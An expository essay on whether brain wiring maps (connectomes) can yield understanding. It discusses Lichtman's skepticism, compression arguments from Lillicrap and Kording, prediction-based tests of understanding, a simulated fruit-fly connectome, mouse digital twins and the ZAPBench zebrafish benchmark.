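The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The list of the brain's connections is 600,000 times larger. A more efficient code would shorten the list, but it would still be far too long to fit in the genome. If every neuron connected only to cells among a million nearby, each connection would take 20 bits to record and the list would still fill 250 terabytes. The list also leaves out the strengths of the synapses.

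The genome therefore cannot specify the connections one by one. They must arise from growth rules, experience or chance. A short growth rule, such as one that connects cells of one type to the nearest cells of another, can produce a great many connections. Experience adds information from the world through the senses, and chance settles the remaining details.

Only the rules might provide a short explanation of why particular connections exist. When connections depend on chance and one outcome works as well as another, it may be enough to give the odds. Lichtman suggested something similar to Carroll about the ear muscles of mice, saying that evolution would have constrained the exact destination of each axon if it mattered for survival. Experience is therefore the most likely source of detail that is both important and hard to compress.

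### Learning rules and unique memories

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, agree with Lichtman about much of this but are more hopeful about finding a short account. They start from artificial neural networks, which are programs with many weights that training adjusts. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but in 2019 nobody could satisfactorily explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

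Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compression with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go. Writers have long tried to distil it into instruction books, but any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect the brain to be at least partly like Go, because the world it learns about is full of peculiarities. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and these facts can't be derived from a general principle. They also reject the comparison with a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

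So they look for the short account in the network's architecture, training goals and learning rules. For the brain, this means studying how genes lay out its anatomy and how experience changes its synapses. They recommend that connectomics focus on large-scale anatomy and recurring motifs, which genes probably specify, rather than on exactly which neurons connect to each other.

This challenges Lichtman, whose maps record exactly that. He could reply, as he told Carroll, that each person has memories nobody else has. Two people with the same learning rules can remember different lives. The rules would explain how both of them learn, but to explain what either one knows, a scientist would also need to know what that person had experienced or how it had changed the brain. Lillicrap and Kording would probably accept this, since they regard learned information as data that nobody can summarise,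 but they think a scientist who knows the recipe already understands a great deal. Lichtman could add that someone has to discover the recipe first. Researchers found several of the worm's growth rules, and the order among the axons in the mouse's neck, because they had mapped individual connections.

Some learned information has turned out to be easier to compress than Lillicrap and Kording expected. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network at first appears only to memorise its examples, then much later suddenly becomes good at new ones. At that point its internal complexity usually falls, as if it had replaced a long list with a general method. This can happen only where a general method exists, as it may for arithmetic but hardly for the events of a particular childhood.

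Estimates of how much a person has learned are very uncertain. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that each might involve megabytes of information. At one megabyte each, the total is 30 gigabytes, which is forty times the capacity of the genome but less than a ten-thousandth of the wiring list. If these figures are right, the wiring list could be compressed enormously and still be far too long for anyone to hold in mind.

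Lichtman does allow for a more general kind of understanding. He told Carroll that if scientists could work out how one experience becomes a wiring diagram, they might be able to extend the idea to others. This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording hope for. He regards it as a hard problem on which nobody has yet made even initial progress.

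## 2025 and 2026: prediction as a new meaning of understanding

A computer might reproduce what a brain does even if nobody can explain the brain briefly. Lichtman's early remarks suggest that he would not have counted this as understanding. In 2020 he told Nautilus that a network with the same wiring diagram as a human brain would be scary, and that people would understand it no better than they understand deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks. "Now, suddenly, we have machines that don't need us anymore," he said. In the same interview, though, he compared the brain to the stock market, where he thought the best way to make money was probably to know how to use the data, regardless of economic theory.

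In late 2024 Lichtman told Carroll that even a worm would be hard to simulate. Researchers hope to build a "digital twin", a working computer copy that receives sensory input and produces behaviour, but a wiring diagram lacks much of what the copy would need. In his interview with Salt, he added that a twin would also need working retinas and working hair cells in the ear, because a brain's activity depends on what reaches it from the eyes and ears. He said that films about uploaded brains show "hello" appearing on a computer screen but don't explain how the brain types it.

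He also told Carroll that a complete description may be the best anyone can manage, which is "a big difference from saying, I now can predict its behavior". So he already regarded prediction as more than description and closer to understanding.

### Three tests of understanding

*From Pixels to Minds*, Lichtman's essay with Viren Jain, appeared in the journal *Daedalus* in early 2026. Jain and Lichtman recall that the project behind the first worm connectome was meant to connect the animal's genes, nervous system and behaviour. The project led to landmark discoveries about how cells descend from one another and how they die, but it did not achieve that goal. They attribute this to complexity. Evolution keeps whatever accidents work, including some "less elegant kludges", and the result is hard to reduce to a simple model that a person can work out by hand. They conclude that researchers need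 AI to interpret connectomes as well as to make them.

They then propose three tests that judge understanding by what a model can do. Given a connectome and data on physiology, such as the strengths of synapses, a model should accurately simulate the circuit's activity under many inputs, including abnormal ones. It should also predict what happens when someone silences particular neurons, cuts connections or changes the strength of synapses. The third test is whether AI models trained on existing connectomes can generate artificial ones that match real ones statistically, and perhaps in how they function.

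The second test is probably the strictest test of whether a model captures cause and effect. A model could simulate ordinary activity by learning which patterns usually follow which, but to predict the effect of a cut, it must be accurate for a brain that no longer behaves as it did in the recordings.

A model could pass the third test without containing any information about a particular individual. For example, a model trained on the ear muscles of mice would reproduce the usual spread of axon sizes, but the other details would be made up.

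The essay keeps Lichtman's doubt about simple explanations and makes it a reason for using AI, but it treats description differently. In 2020 Lichtman said he would retreat to description. In the essay, he and Jain call maps foundational but want to move beyond "purely descriptive cataloging".

It is hard to tell how far Lichtman himself had changed his mind. In support of the first test, the essay cites an article that Jain published alone in 2023, so some of the emphasis on simulation may have come from him. When Lichtman spoke to Blanding in 2025, he sounded much as he had five years earlier. He said that the complexity of the wiring diagram cannot be put into sentences, and that "we just want to see what's out there." He did not mention prediction, but in the same year he co-wrote *ZAPBench* (2025), a public test of how well models predict the activity of a zebrafish's brain. He seems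 to have taken up prediction as a goal without giving up his earlier one.

In the essay, Lichtman is also more optimistic about brain-like machines than he was in 2020. He and Jain hope that wiring maps will help engineers design more powerful AI that needs less data and energy. They ask whether brains contain anything like the attention mechanism of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. But they say that detailed computer replicas of brain activity would raise serious questions about the self, free will and consciousness.

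### A fly with untrained wiring

The most direct evidence on how much a wiring map can predict comes from a fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses in each connection came from the map. Software had predicted from the microscope images which neurons excite their targets and which inhibit them. The remaining settings came from an earlier model of the fly brain. The team did not train the network on any task.

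They then connected it to a simulated body with two fixed rules. One turns odours and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and the other turns the activity of the leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, walked through nine arenas where walls hid a total of 32 odour sources.

| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
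| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired at random, with each neuron's number and signs of connections kept | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The last result supports what Lichtman told Salt about sense organs. The same commands that had taken the fly to nearly every source were almost useless once it could no longer respond to what it smelled.

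The network did less well on individual pathways. Before running the tests, Minnick and colleagues wrote down what would count as success for 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was known from earlier experiments, and seven passed. For example, stimulating the sugar sensors activated a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed that neuron, as in a real fly. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 percent of its target's input.

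Some failures show what the map lacks. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, but in the simulation it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, an electrical junction joins the two cells, but the map contained only 13 ordinary synapses between them. The pathway worked once the team added a substitute for the junction by hand. Some passes were only partial. Two types of steering neuron passed because they increased leg activity on the correct side, but this turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

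The team also had to change the strength of one class of synapse. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons of the mushroom body that represent smells. In the unaltered network, it activated 68 percent, and two unrelated odours produced nearly the same pattern, so training on one changed the response to the other just as much. Minnick and colleagues reduced the output of one group of neurons in the smell pathway to 15 percent of its original level. Odours then activated about 7 percent of the Kenyon cells, and most of the effect of training stayed with the trained odour. The wiring did not show the right strength, and the team could choose it only because other researchers had recorded from Kenyon cells in living flies.

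In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) cautions that modellers often adjust the unmeasured settings until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the rewired network, which puts the rewired network at a disadvantage in the comparison. Liu also tuned each network separately, and then did so only within the range that data from real flies allow.

In a model of how flies learn about smells, the real output wiring of the Kenyon cells scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version on a memory scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was the same when Liu tuned the networks separately, but with realistic settings the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the shuffled version. With the mix of active Kenyon cells that imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn. Liu attributes this failure to the model, not the fly's wiring. Other claims held in every version of the test.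 For instance, the fly's internal compass needs its particular pattern of connections to hold a direction.

Minnick and colleagues did not tune either of their networks for navigation. But the settings came from a model built on real wiring, so a rewired fly with its own settings might do better than 18 percent, though it would have to improve a great deal to reach 95 percent.

### A mouse model built from activity

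In a 2025 study, Andreas Tolias of Stanford and his colleagues modeled the mouse visual cortex from recordings of its activity, without data on its wiring. According to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, they recorded brain activity while mice watched action films, then used the recordings to train a network much as developers train a language model on text. The trained network is a digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex that predicts how its neurons would respond to visual input that was not in the training data.

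SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience* reports that the predictions were accurate for new videos and still images. The model also inferred the locations and types of thousands of neurons and how they connected. The researchers compared these inferences with electron microscope images of the same mice. SynBioBeta says the two matched with "stunning precision", which is a journalist's description and not a measurement.

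The mouse model learned only from recordings of activity, so it cannot show how much the wiring alone explains. It does show that a model can predict activity well without a wiring map. If its predictions about connections are as accurate as SynBioBeta suggests, recordings of activity also contain a good deal of information about the wiring.

ZAPBench may help settle what a wiring diagram adds. Researchers recorded the activity of a young zebrafish's whole brain, neuron by neuron, for two hours while it saw different visual patterns. Models must forecast this activity. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a model that adjusts each neuron's properties according to its recent activity. The model also learns a correction for the whole system in place of the missing wiring diagram.

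Once researchers can add the same fish's real wiring to the models, they can fairly test whether wiring maps are necessary, as Lichtman and Movshon dispute. If the real connections improved the forecasts, especially of what happens after someone silences part of the brain, Lichtman's case would be stronger. Movshon's case would be stronger if models did just as well with connections learned in training.

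### Prediction without explanation

There is good reason to count an accurate model as understanding, even if nobody can say how it works, because researchers can find out when it is wrong. They can test its predictions against the next experiment, so they don't have to accept it for being the kind of appealing idea that Lichtman distrusts.

Such a model is also useful for experiments. Tolias told SynBioBeta that "experiments that would take years could be completed in hours." Researchers could silence thousands of neurons in the twin, one at a time, then repeat only the most interesting cases in a mouse. They can also read the state of every unit in the twin at any time, which nobody can do in the animal.

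But Lichtman's own remark from 2020 implies that scientists who simulated a brain they did not understand would then have two systems to explain. The simulation would, however, be easier to experiment on than the brain.

A model can also do well for the wrong reasons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built networks with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained them to detect motion. According to *FlyHack* (2026), a later examination of this work, the networks had 64 cell types and 734 adjustable values. They predicted the responses of many types of real cell, although the team had never fitted them to recordings from a fly.

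Liu points out a difficulty with this impressive result. The team trained 50 versions of the model, and two groups of them had almost the same average error on the motion task (5.297 and 5.316), but one type of motion-sensing cell preferred opposite directions in the two groups. At least one group must have that cell wrong, and nobody can tell which from the scores.

More recordings could help. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work which found that one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small share of the neurons can narrow down the possibilities. Jain and Lichtman's plan to have AI infer synaptic strengths from maps and recordings relies on the same idea. The plan should produce more accurate models, but they may not be easier to understand.

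Wiring maps have also led to explanations that a person can follow. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe two types of neuron in the fly that form a kind of switch. One receives input from a group of visual cells called LC10a and inhibits another group called LC10c, while the other does the reverse. Researchers who saw this pattern in the map proposed that it controls how the fly responds to objects the size of another fly. The map also showed that neurons involved in aggression connect to this circuit, so the researchers predicted that aggression would affect the switch. Experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch. The explanation fits in a few sentences and led to a testable prediction, but it covers only a few cell types, and Lichtman's doubt is about whole brains.

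If a model could predict the effects of many different injuries and drugs, its makers would understand something about the brain, because they would know what causes what and could use that knowledge. But they would still lack what Lichtman described to Carroll, a gist that lets a person forget the details. Jain and Lichtman avoid this problem by redefining "understanding". Their new definition is reasonable as a research goal, but it does not answer Carroll's question.

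An explanation that people can understand might still come later. Jain and Lichtman doubt explanations people work out by hand, but expect AI to find hidden rules in the wiring. Guitchounts ended his *Nautilus* article with the hope that machines might one day explain the brain's patterns to us.

### Simulating a human brain

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the simulated fly. Computer clusters can already run networks with nearly as many neurons as a human brain if the neurons are simple enough, so the harder problem is knowing what to put into them.

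Even a complete map of a human brain would leave values to fill in, as the fly's did. Minnick and colleagues could correct their simulated fly's sense of smell because they had recordings to compare it with. According to ZAPBench, the young zebrafish is the only vertebrate whose whole brain researchers can currently record at the level of single cells, so nobody could check a simulated human brain in the same detail.
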